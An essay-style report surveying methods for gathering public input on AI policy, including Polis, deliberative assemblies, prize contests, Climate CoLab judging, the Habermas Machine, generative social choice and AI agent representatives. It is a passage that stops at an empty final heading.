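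One project in CIP's 2025 competition for uses of the data compared responses from more than 40 countries and found that people in developed countries focused on the ethics of AI, while those in developing countries prioritised economic concerns. If a global assembly's agenda is written in a rich country, it might therefore give too little time to incomes and jobs. However, participants in poorer countries may be wealthier and better connected than their neighbours, whose priorities could differ from theirs.

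The same project concluded that low trust in institutions makes people more sceptical of AI, whatever its technical merits. A survey can show that low trust and scepticism are correlated, but not that one causes the other. People may distrust both institutions and AI because they have seen officials misuse technology. In that case, a campaign to restore trust would achieve little unless officials also changed how they used AI.

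### Little exchange of reasons

*Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) distinguishes platforms like Polis, which add up opinions, from platforms like Kialo, which arrange arguments for and against a claim in a tree. Participants on platforms like Polis vote on other people's conclusions without having to consider the reasons for them. A Polis statement can contain a reason, but nobody can reply to it directly. The developers left out replies because threads make it easy for individuals to take a discussion off topic.

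Participants also spend little time on Polis. Gelauff found that half of all first visits lasted less than about four minutes, and only 8.5% of participants could be shown to have returned for another session. People took about 10% longer over a vote when they disagreed with the majority, which may be a sign of some reflection, but a few extra seconds can't replace hearing from an expert or a neighbour. Polis therefore measures first reactions more than considered judgement. That may be good enough for a familiar subject such as taxis, but most people have spent much less time thinking about AI that could do most human work.

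*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) examined Polis data in which participants had divided into two groups. It suggests that, even without discussion to test vague statements, bridging depends less on each group reading its own meaning into a statement than on concrete solutions that both can support. The insurance rule for Uber drivers fits this finding. It is unclear whether the same would be true of transformative AI, where concrete solutions are harder to find.

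### Who votes, and how often

A conversation with many participants can still be unrepresentative. The largest conversation in Gelauff's study had more than 33,000 participants and about two million votes, but Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement, ran it to ask its early supporters what the movement should stand for. The results could guide the movement but not show what Germans in general wanted. The organisers of the Uber discussion used Facebook advertisements to attract people from different places and a balance of men and women, but this method helps only with the differences that organisers think of. A safer approach is to invite a random sample and analyse its votes separately from those of people who find the website themselves.

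Organised voting is a particular danger when the score gives small groups a veto. Suppose the 18 members of the small group in the earlier example agreed to reject statement A. The statement's total support would fall only from 76% to 69%, but its score would drop from 0.36 to 0.04. An AI company's staff could do the same to a proposal for compulsory safety tests if they voted similarly enough for Polis to put them in their own group.

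Fewer than 18 people may be enough, because Polis normally recognises participants by a cookie, a small file stored in their browser, and someone who deletes it can vote again as a new person. Gelauff excluded two conversations from his study because he doubted the integrity of the votes. Individual invitations or a login would make cheating harder, but they would also make it harder to join, and some people would be less willing to criticise their government or employer if they had to identify themselves.

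### The first statements

The organiser's seed statements influence what people talk about. The median conversation in Gelauff's study opened with 23. If they are all about privacy and jobs, the first participants may not think to mention loss of control. If someone raises it later, few people may see the statement, because early participants have already left. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements also collect more votes.

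Moderators also have a large influence. In conversations with many statements, they rejected about 45% of participants' submissions. Some of these were probably repetitive or off topic. But because Polis does not notify authors of what happened to their statements, an organiser could keep out an awkward proposal without anyone noticing.

The software then decides which statements to show most often. Polis prioritizes statements that are new, separate the groups or attract agreement. After ten votes, a statement with unanimous agreement gets 121 times the priority of one with unanimous disagreement, if they are otherwise alike. A few early passes can also make a statement rarely appear for a long time. Prioritizing statements this way means participants spend less time voting on unpopular ideas, but an unusual proposal may stop appearing before the people who would support it arrive. From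 March 2025 to July 2026, a bug prevented Polis from applying these priorities, so conversations from that period are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

*Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy also promote a particular idea of what democracy is. The priority rule, for example, reflects the view that time is better spent on potential agreement than on opposition. Many people would accept that view for a transport policy. But a small group's total opposition may be what a government most needs to hear when the question is whether to build AI that could replace most workers.

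Organisers could reduce these problems by finishing the list of statements before voting starts. People with opposing views would write the seed statements together, and participants would have a week to add their own. Moderators would publish every rejected statement with a reason. Everyone would then vote on a fixed list of about 30 statements, which would leave far fewer gaps in the table for the software to fill. That is roughly the number of votes that participants in Gelauff's study typically cast on a first visit. When the list was that short, the median participant voted on 93% of it, compared with 15% in conversations with many statements.

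### Alternating wide and deep discussion

The Computational Democracy Project says that organisers usually pass Polis results to a smaller group for discussion, and that each can inform the other over several rounds. In 2022 Austria held five Polis conversations with more than 5,000 participants alongside its national climate assembly. vTaiwan used a similar sequence for AI regulation, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025). An online Polis round identified five opinion groups, and the results guided a face-to-face workshop, where organisers recorded how opinions changed during the discussion.

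The British think tank Demos designed its Waves project around this kind of alternation. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first trial, in the London borough of Camden. The subject was social care for adults, not AI, but the method would work for either. The trial had four phases:

1. More than 1,200 residents answered one question online: what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care and support?
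2. Organisers randomly selected 41 of these residents to reflect Camden's population. The group learned about social care and discussed it in three online sessions.
3. Demos asked residents across the borough what they thought of the group's ideas.
4. The smaller group would meet again to consider the responses and reach its conclusions.

The first phase lets many people influence the agenda, and the second gives a few of them time to learn and compare reasons. In the third, the group can learn that an idea which made sense to them after three sessions seems wrong to everyone else, while they can still explain or change it. An ordinary assembly would discover this only after publishing its report. But the 41 members came from people who had chosen to answer the first question, so residents with no interest in the subject could not be selected.

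Demos also tested whether the small groups needed human facilitators. For part of each session, participants ran the discussion themselves, and the software prompted anyone who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Depending on the session, 83% to 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas. Even so, quieter people often said little, and several participants found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. Some also wanted to see one another during the audio-only discussions. Demos concludes that it is too early to say whether groups can do without facilitators.

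A government could use the same four phases to ask about slowing AI development. In the first round, it would ask people what they most wanted to gain from AI and most feared losing. A smaller group would turn the answers into specific conditions for releasing very powerful systems, and the wider public would vote on each condition. For that vote, the government should invite a new random sample as well as the first-round participants. If only the first-round participants supported a condition, the smaller group would know it still had to persuade everyone else.

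## What can prize competitions and open challenges add?

A challenge is an open call, usually with prizes, for entries that answer a set question. An entry can set out a plan, while a short statement on Polis only has room for an opinion. Entrants may work on one answer for weeks, so a commissioning body receives far fewer contributions than it would on a platform, but each is much more detailed. Organisers have used challenges on AI to imagine desirable futures, find better ways of consulting the public, and learn more from survey data.

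Organisers begin with a brief that sets the question and any assumptions entrants must accept. They then decide who may enter, what an entry must contain and how the judges will score it. They can add a public stage in which anyone may comment or vote. They also set the prizes and plan what to do with the winning ideas. This last step is easy to neglect because a challenge can look successful at the awards even if nobody ever uses the results.

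### Imagining a good 2045

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute invited people to describe a plausible world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which they would like to live. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* lists the ground rules. Every entry had to take place in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. The United States, the European Union and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, and there had been no major wars or other global catastrophes. An entry had four parts:

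- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for each year
- two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045
- short answers to more than a dozen questions, including how the world had kept AGI safe, avoided an arms race and changed the distribution of wealth
- an original picture, video, piece of music or other work that was not text

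The parts of each entry had to fit together, so an entrant who claimed that AI had ended poverty also had to say when it happened, which institution brought it about and how a formerly poor person now spent the day. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*, Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, gives the example of a character who gets into a self-driving car. The writer has to decide who owns the car and whether it reports a passenger who has been drinking. People discussing autonomous transport in general might never consider those questions.

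The contest drew entries from 144 teams, made up of 352 people in 44 countries. The judges chose 20 finalists, and the public had a month to read the finalists' worlds and say which they liked. Namgyal and Hanschke, two doctoral students whose team won a third prize, write that the institute decided the final ranking. The judges had planned to take the public's comments into account, so readers could influence the result but not determine it.

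Sources differ on the prize money. The institute's page gives a total of up to $100,000, while *IEEE Spectrum*'s article *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) gives up to $140,000. Aguirre listed one prize of $20,000, two of $10,000, five of $2,000 and ten of $1,000, plus up to five discretionary prizes of $2,000. These add up to at most $70,000, but the institute doubled the prize for a team of five because it wanted people to work together. The total could reach $140,000 if every prize went to a team of that size.

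The finalists' worlds differed in ways that a pollster would probably not have thought to ask about. Rebecca Rapple of Portland, Oregon, imagined a single AI connected to nearly everyone's brain. People trust this AI but do not directly control it. It has devised a currency that people earn by helping others and that loses value if they hoard it. A team of three from Nairobi imagined more than 1,000 separate AGIs that are raised among people like human children and have their own rights. These AGIs organise "digital nations" that people can join wherever they live. A reader who likes one world and dislikes the other learns something about how much power they would give an AI, and over what.

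### Wishful assumptions

When the Future of Life Institute announced its contest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, some readers thought the ground rules made a plausible entry impossible. They expected AGI to lead to far more powerful systems within a few years, which would upset any balance of power. One of the people behind the rules replied that such rapid change was not certain. The organisers wanted to vary one thing at a time, so they added AGI and kept much of the rest of the world familiar.

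Another commenter made a more general criticism with an analogy. Suppose someone had asked in January 2020 for optimistic stories about the new coronavirus. Writers would have imagined a less infectious virus, masks that worked better and a public that followed every rule. Officials who based their plans on those stories would have chosen policies too weak for the real virus. Similarly, entrants who want to describe a happy 2045 can assume AI is easy to control, although nobody can choose how hard that problem is.

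This objection matters little for finding out what people value, since Rapple's readers can say whether they want an AI in their heads without believing it will happen, but it matters a great deal for finding policies, which was also one of the institute's goals. The commenter suggested telling entrants to start from a realistic situation and describe the actions, however difficult, that would improve it. Organisers could go further and assign the hard conditions themselves, for example by having half of the entrants assume rapid progress and fierce competition between companies, and the other half slow progress, so that nobody could choose the easier scenario.

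### Paying for new ways to consult people

Organizers can also use a challenge to ask how to consult the public instead of what the future should be. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten $100,000 grants for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Anyone could apply. Each winning team had to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 participants, publish a report and release its code for others to use.

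OpenAI gave applicants a list of sample questions, such as when an AI assistant may give medical advice and how it should talk about public figures. It restricted the questions to the behaviour of models so that it could test a modified model against the original. Jobs and the distribution of wealth were outside the scope, though OpenAI acknowledged that people could decide these matters democratically too. The company said that the answers mattered less than improving the process, and that the experiments would not bind it, at least for now. Reviewers were to consider, among other things, how a team would protect minority opinions, deal with fake accounts and measure whether its method worked.

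OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries and had backgrounds that included law, journalism and peacebuilding. Some teams built discussion tools, and others worked on voting methods or on turning people's values into a form developers could use to train a model.

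The published timetable left 20 days between the application deadline and the choice of winners, and 14 weeks from then until the final reports. Fourteen weeks is long enough to test software on 500 people, but not to find out whether they still hold the same views a year later.

The timetable is particularly awkward because OpenAI found that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. Part of this may be chance, because two samples of a few hundred people will differ by several points even if nobody has changed their mind. OpenAI concluded that a process should be thorough enough to capture values that rarely change, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect real changes.

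Recruitment was another difficulty. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of what it does. Most teams struggled to reach people with little internet access, and the tools sometimes worked poorly with the language or context of the people the teams did reach. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition performed badly in Tagalog and other Philippine languages.

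The teams also ran into disagreements that voting could not resolve. In every session one team held, a few participants believed it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. A majority vote would have overruled them. The team used a method for finding support across groups, and every guideline it produced with American participants had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. The few who objected on principle may still have been unhappy, since a proposal can pass in every party without satisfying a minority spread across all of them.

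Participants were wary of AI in the process. Some were nervous about letting it write policy and wanted to know when organisers used it. They trusted the process more when people had a clear part in it, such as when experts edited the AI's draft or participants held a final vote. One clause, under which a policy should be updated regularly as AI develops, won 85% support on average.

Paying in advance was fairer to applicants than a prize would have been. Applicants whom OpenAI turned down lost only the time it took to apply. In the Worldbuilding Contest, every team had to finish a timeline, two stories, a set of essays and a work of art before judging. There were at most 23 prizes, so at least 121 of the 144 teams received no money for their work.

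### Prizes for using existing data

In 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) launched a challenge to see what people would do with survey answers from its Global Dialogues. Entrants could submit almost anything based on the data, including research papers, films, games, poems and new tests for AI models. The challenge drew many people for a prize fund of only $10,000. CIP counts more than 500 participants from 30 countries, whereas OpenAI's *Democratizing AI*, the announcement of the winners' event, reports that over 400 people registered.

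The overall winner was a detective game for children. Players investigate, for instance, why a child in rural India might welcome an AI diagnosis when the nearest doctor is hours away, and why a child whose grandparents lived under surveillance might fear facial recognition. Another winning project invites people to write limericks with an AI, using words that are hard to translate, and see what the AI misunderstands.

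These entries could bring the survey to people who would never look at the raw data, but they are less useful for finding out what the answers mean. The judges scored entries on storytelling, creativity and applicability, none of which rewards checking carefully whether a pattern in the data is real. An analyst who correctly reported that the samples were too small to compare countries would have been unlikely to win. CIP could have added a prize for the best correction of a published finding, which would have cost little and made its other results more trustworthy.

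### Who should judge?

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has run open challenges for much longer through Climate CoLab, a website it launched in 2009 to collect proposals on climate change. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, project leader Thomas Malone describes an early mistake. In the first year, anyone could propose a plan and anyone could vote. The winner, "350 ppm or bust", would have cut emissions in every region of the world by almost 99% in 20 years. Voters liked the low level of carbon dioxide that would result, but every expert the organisers consulted said such a fast reduction was impossible without a global catastrophe.

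From then on, experts chose the finalists and the public voted only on those. Malone reasons that experts know what is feasible and the public knows what it wants. Without expert screening, a contest on AI could easily produce the same kind of result, with a plan for every country to stop AI development next month beating a plan for inspections that governments might accept.

But experts on AI disagree about feasibility more than Malone's experts did about that plan. If every judge on a panel thought that rival countries would never accept inspections, the panel could remove every proposal for a verified slowdown before the public saw it. It would be safer to accept any entry that at least one qualified judge considers workable, and to publish the reasons for every rejection. This would still screen out impossible plans while letting voters consider those that are merely unpopular with experts.

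Expert time is expensive, so Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues (2025), in *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems*, tested two substitutes for expert judges. They took 26 proposals from each of four Climate CoLab contests, on subjects ranging from public attitudes to energy supply. A jury of experts had already decided which proposals should advance to the next round. The researchers recruited 200 respondents through an online job site and excluded 57 as bots or fraudulent. The other 143 each rated six proposals on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, rate every proposal 30 times.

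The researchers measured agreement with the jury by averaging the percentage of the jury's choices that the crowd or model also advanced and the percentage of the jury's rejections that it also rejected. Advancing every proposal would score 50%, the average of 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The table gives the scores under two rules. The first rule advances every proposal with an average rating of at least 2.5. The second advances the proposals with the highest average ratings, in the same number as the jury advanced.

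| Contest, from least to most specialised | Crowd, pass mark | Model, pass mark | Crowd, ranked | Model, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and behaviour | 79% | 50% | 77% | 80% |
| Adaptation to climate change | 56% | 50% | 66% | 74% |
| Land use | 50% | 50% | 54% | 69% |
| Energy supply | 50% | 50% | 69% | 76% |

The model was useless with a pass mark because it rated nearly everything about 3.5 and so rejected nothing. The crowd did well on attitudes but also passed everything in the two most specialised contests. Ranking solved this problem, since even a generous judge rates some proposals higher than others. Gimpel and colleagues suggest that a language model may be a better replacement for experts than a crowd. The model cost about two cents per proposal.

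The model's lead is smaller than it looks. In a contest with 26 proposals, replacing one wrong choice with a right one raises a ranked score by about 8 points, so the model beat the crowd by no more than two proposals in any contest. The jury is also an imperfect standard, because it typically had two to five members and nobody yet knows which proposals would have worked. Robert Laubacher, who co-wrote the study, advises Climate CoLab.

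Models newer than GPT-3.5 still have trouble with a similar task. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers, who compared pairs of research proposals without knowing who or what had written them. It then tested 14 AI judges against those votes. On overall quality, the judges' agreement scores ranged from about 60% to 73%, and most were in the low to mid 60s. Agreement was lowest on feasibility, which is what Climate CoLab needed its experts to assess, and only three of the 14 judges scored above 60% on it. Organisers with thousands of entries could use a model to rank them roughly, but people who know the subject should decide which plans are feasible and should also read a random sample of the low-ranked ones.

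A model can also introduce faults that human judges might not have. When Gimpel and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 six proposals at once, it tended to prefer those that came first, so they had it compare proposals in pairs instead.

### Dividing the work into steps

Few people will write a 24-year history of the future. Malone addressed a similar problem in climate policy by dividing the subject into smaller contests and combining the results. Later entrants could reuse earlier proposals as parts of a larger plan. For AI, separate contests could cover how to detect a secret training run, how to share the income from automation and how to retrain workers. Entrants in a final contest could then combine the best answers into a national strategy.

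MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Futures CoLab* applies the same idea to writing scenarios. It was built for experts, whom organisers guide through four online steps in four weeks:

1. Participants suggest drivers, meaning developments that could influence the future in question, and vote on which would have the greatest impact.
2. They combine drivers that might occur together, for example because one would cause another, and vote again.
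3. A facilitator turns the combinations into axes. Each axis is an uncertainty with two opposite outcomes, and crossing two axes gives four scenarios. Participants comment on the proposed axes.
4. Participants answer questions about life in each scenario, and a writer turns their answers into stories.

Bachmann, König and colleagues, in *Using Collective Intelligence to Assess the Future with the Pandemic Supermind*, describe a 2019 version in which more than 100 experts considered health and trust up to 2040. The experts suggested 278 drivers, which the organisers sorted into 29 groups with the help of software. Participants then prioritised 18 items, which led to 14 possible axes. The organisers chose two: whether AI and large datasets would lead to great medical advances or disappoint, and whether everyone would benefit or only the privileged. In the scenario called "A world of difference",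 AI works well but many people have no access to the results.

Someone with an hour to spare can contribute a driver or an objection, which makes the method much less demanding than the Worldbuilding Contest. The first two steps don't require specialists, so organisers could open them to the public. But the organisers have more influence over the result. Two axes cannot include a third uncertainty, and a participant whose greatest worry was losing control of AI would have been unable to express it in a choice between good and bad access to medicine.

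### Who enters and what wins

By July 2017, more than 600,000 people had visited Climate CoLab and more than 78,000 had registered, but only about 1,250, fewer than 2% of registered members, had contributed to a proposal, according to *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019). The proposals therefore reflect the views of a small and unusually motivated group, however many countries the visitors came from.

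The Worldbuilding Contest required even more commitment. Namgyal and Hanschke's team of five met every week, wrote drafts in between and then worked through a whole weekend. A single parent with two jobs would have found that hard. Some forum readers said the compulsory artwork put them off because they could write but not draw. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that one of the second prizes went to researchers at two Cambridge centres that study AI and threats to humanity. These researchers had a large advantage over anyone new to the subject.

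Still, outsiders can do well when the format allows it. MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *Climate CoLab* reports that the ideas judged most promising were 3% to 5% more likely to come from people with less experience of climate change and no graduate education. The difference is small, but it suggests that a contest limited to specialists would have missed good proposals.

The sponsor's brief influences what a contest produces at least as much as the choice of entrants does. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute asked for hopeful worlds and received them. Two years later it asked for material on the dangers of superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. The institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* reports more than 180 entries, from which nine judges chose six winners to share $70,000. Neither contest could have shown whether people are hopeful or afraid. Keep The Future Human's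 *Creative Contest* had an even narrower aim. It offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital media that would spread the ideas in the sponsor's own essay, which is reasonable for a campaign but doesn't consult the public.

Several contests on the future took place in 2026, and they mostly rewarded good storytelling. Entrants to the *Future Vision XPRIZE* submitted a film trailer of up to three minutes and an outline of up to 12 pages, with finals scheduled for 25 September in Los Angeles. The judges included the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the novelist Neal Stephenson. The Protopian Prize's *Write the story of humanity's future* invited fiction about gradual, achievable progress and had a category for public AI. MIT's *Envisioning the Future of Computing Prize* drew entries from 60 students, and Rachel Sava won the $10,000 grand prize for an essay on what might happen if companies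 sold AI-powered brain interfaces for non-medical use. A good film may make people care about a future, but the Worldbuilding Contest's format is more useful to officials because its timeline shows which decision would have to come first.

### Did any entry change a decision?

Anna Yelizarova, who managed the Worldbuilding Contest, hoped that new institutions in the entries could become real policy efforts. There was some precedent in a 2019 meeting where the institute had 40 to 50 people imagine a future world together. They came up with AI assistants that would have a duty to act in their user's interest, as a lawyer does for a client. Aguirre says this idea led to two published papers, though it came from a meeting rather than an open contest.

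After the contest, the Future of Life Institute made a podcast about the eight worlds that had won the top prizes, but stressed that it was "not endorsing any one idea". *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) presents a screenwriting competition about desirable futures as another follow-up. The institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* also lists a worldbuilding course and a website of AI scenarios, but no law, company rule or campaign that began with an entry. The contest seems to have served the institute's aim of encouraging hopeful stories better than its aim of finding policies.

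Climate CoLab had sponsors that could act on the results, including the World Bank, the UN Environment Programme, and state and city governments. Winners also presented their ideas to people who might carry them out. MIT's summary of the project gives the number of selected proposals, more than 150, but not how many were put into practice.

OpenAI's grants have the clearest recorded effect. When the company published the lessons from the programme in January 2024, it announced a new "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input and to try out the grantees' prototypes. The programme as a whole led to this decision about staff and research, but the decision does not show that any grantee's results changed what a model may say.

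Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, received 135 submissions to a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The sponsor of such a contest could make any effect on its views easier to see by publishing its estimates before and after reading the entries, with the reasons for any difference.

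Governments could make a similar commitment. Bachmann and colleagues warn that such exercises are useful only if policymakers take part early and promise to consider the results. Swiss officials could promise, before opening a contest on conditions for releasing powerful AI, to answer each of the five best proposals in writing ahead of the 2027 summit in Geneva. A citizens' assembly could then question the five teams and decide which proposal to support.

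## Can AI systems mediate a discussion or speak for its participants?

Deliberation needs someone to read what each participant thinks and draft a text they might all accept. A human facilitator can do this for ten people but not for ten thousand. An AI mediator takes over this work by summarising views or drafting joint statements. An agent representative interviews a person and then argues for their views in a discussion with other agents, so the person does not have to attend.

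### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a mediator and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on British adults, usually in groups of five. Members of a group never spoke to one another directly. Each question took about 15 minutes:

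1. Participants had five minutes to write an opinion in private, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
2. A language model drafted many candidate statements for the group (32, for instance), which combined the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model used each participant's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings. Participants then ranked the top four themselves, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), and the same rule picked a winner.
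5. Participants privately criticised the winner. The system used their critiques to write and select revised statements, and participants chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Counting only first choices would work badly here, because the model may write several versions of the same statement. Suppose three of the five participants want to lower the voting age, and the model drafts three similar statements in favour and one against. If each supporter has a different favourite, the count is 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the statement against wins. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. Each statement in favour beats the one against by three votes to two, so one of them wins. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, with each chain rated by its narrowest win.

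The predicted rankings and the voting rule did more than any other part of the system to win participants' support, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* The researchers had trained the second model on rankings by earlier participants. This small, specially trained system outperformed a version that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model given only instructions.

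### Results from 5,734 people

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to write statements for the other five. These mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the human mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

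According to the paper's summary, outside judges also rated the AI higher for perceived fairness. The detailed results are more mixed. The 155 judges found the AI's statements clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another set of participants rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their division did not change. However, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's.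 The benefit may therefore come from having any mediator who collects views privately and proposes a text, although the AI has the advantage of needing seconds instead of minutes.

The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of participants on average, and the researchers estimated that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the critiques. Even so, people were more likely to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, than towards the minority, which grew in 20% to 26%.

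The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people that met for three one-hour sessions in 2023. The researchers recruited only these 200 to match the UK population, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as representative of it. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit stayed the same. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But members did not hear from experts, and none of the nine questions was about AI.

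### Criticism since 2024

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with human groups. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports an automated test with a small open model. Drafting 50 candidate statements scored no better than drafting one (15.55 and 15.54, where lower is better), although more candidates should help by giving the voting rule more to choose from. This is weak evidence against the original system, because no people rated the statements and a language model calculated the scores.

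It is also unclear whether the method would work for large groups. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, which several of the system's developers co-wrote, warns that statements for thousands of people might become short and bland. It suggests dividing 1,000 people among 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, merge the tables in clusters of ten, then merge the clusters. Participants could compare their own table's statement with the final one. But a view held by 100 of the 1,000 people would have about one supporter at each table, and if most tables left it out, later rounds would be unlikely to bring it back.

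Other critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards agreement. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that participants may endorse it as a fair account. But the system selects whatever it predicts participants will like. A group discussing whether to slow AI development might approve a statement that AI should be safe and benefit everyone, and a minister reading it would not learn whether the group favoured slowing down.

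### A short list instead of one statement

Generative social choice produces several statements, which may contradict one another, and tries to represent each group in proportion to its size. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement and to write statements that appeal to a chosen number of people in a group.

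Suppose 100 people have written opinions and the organisers want five statements, each representing 20 people. The process first searches for the statement that a group of 20 would all rate as highly as possible. It assigns those 20 people to the statement and sets them aside, then repeats the step with the remaining people until everyone has a statement. Writing for groups of 20 avoids statements limited to what all 100 people can accept, as well as statements that might appeal to only one person.

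If the model performed both tasks perfectly, there could be no group of 20 or more people who were each assigned a statement they rate below 6 out of 7 but who would all give some other statement a 6. Real models make mistakes, but the sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), proves that a weaker version of this guarantee still holds when the errors are limited.

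In a trial on abortion policy, the process turned the opinions of 100 Americans into five statements. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched an equal number to each statement. In this second group, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. Boehmer and colleagues mention a later pilot, with hundreds of participants, on how far chatbots should adapt to each user.

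They also let organisers limit the total number of words. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with one short statement for each side makes the two look equally common. Their rule would give the larger group nine-tenths of the words, so a reader could judge its relative size from the list.

Small groups can still go unrepresented. In a list of five statements, a view is guaranteed a place only if at least 20% of participants support it. In an AP-NORC poll, 8% of Americans said AI was developing too slowly. A group that size would be guaranteed a statement only if the list had at least 13 and its members agreed on what theirs should say.

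### Agents that argue about AI policy

Participants in all these processes still have to do some of the work. *Habermolt* (2026), which presents a platform where AI agents represent people, points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Such agents would remove most of that burden.

In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested such agents on AI policy in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind. They first used simulated people. A language model wrote the life stories of 368 imaginary Americans and answered questions as each of them. An agent interviewed each persona and then represented it in a group of five. In each round, every agent sent one message, and then a separate AI system called the Policy Writer revised a draft policy.

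In the first 1,000 deliberations, agents wrote rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents working together. Every group agreed at the earliest opportunity. The policies were much alike, and 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem. Personas found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of other groups' policies.

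Agents may also agree more readily than people do. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) gave agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in 100 groups. In two comparisons designed to treat people and agents alike, the agents' rate of full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points higher than the people's. The agents' agreement did not indicate whether their answer was right.

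Anthis and colleagues therefore replaced the general statements with budgets, in which agents had to divide 100% of a fund among four priorities. On AI and the economy, for example, the priorities were growth, legal protection for human jobs, higher taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income. Most people could approve a statement that favoured all four, but in the budget, more for one meant less for another.

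### How to make an agent more influential

The researchers analyzed 5,947 deliberations on budgets for six subjects, after dropping 53 in which a model refused to discuss biological research. They measured each agent's influence by comparing the group's final budget with the one its persona wanted. If a persona wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half of their total is 20, so the budgets are 80% alike.

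An agent had more influence if its persona included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. Exaggerated numbers also helped, but less than honest ones. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to rely on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference.

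These effects were small but not negligible. In a repeat of the experiment with Google's Gemini models, the final budget was 75.0% similar to what a persona wanted if its agent took part and 68.8% similar if it did not, a difference of 6.2 points. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, so a persona that asked for 100-word messages instead of 5-word ones would gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having an agent. Asking for specific numbers added 2.5 points.

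People who learned that long-winded, stubborn agents have an advantage would tell their own agents to behave that way. If everyone did so, the advantage would disappear and the discussion would be worse. Organisers could prevent some of this by giving every agent the same model and word limit and by changing the speaking order each round. They should not ban stubbornness, because some people have good reason to refuse a compromise.

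### What 746 people thought of their agents

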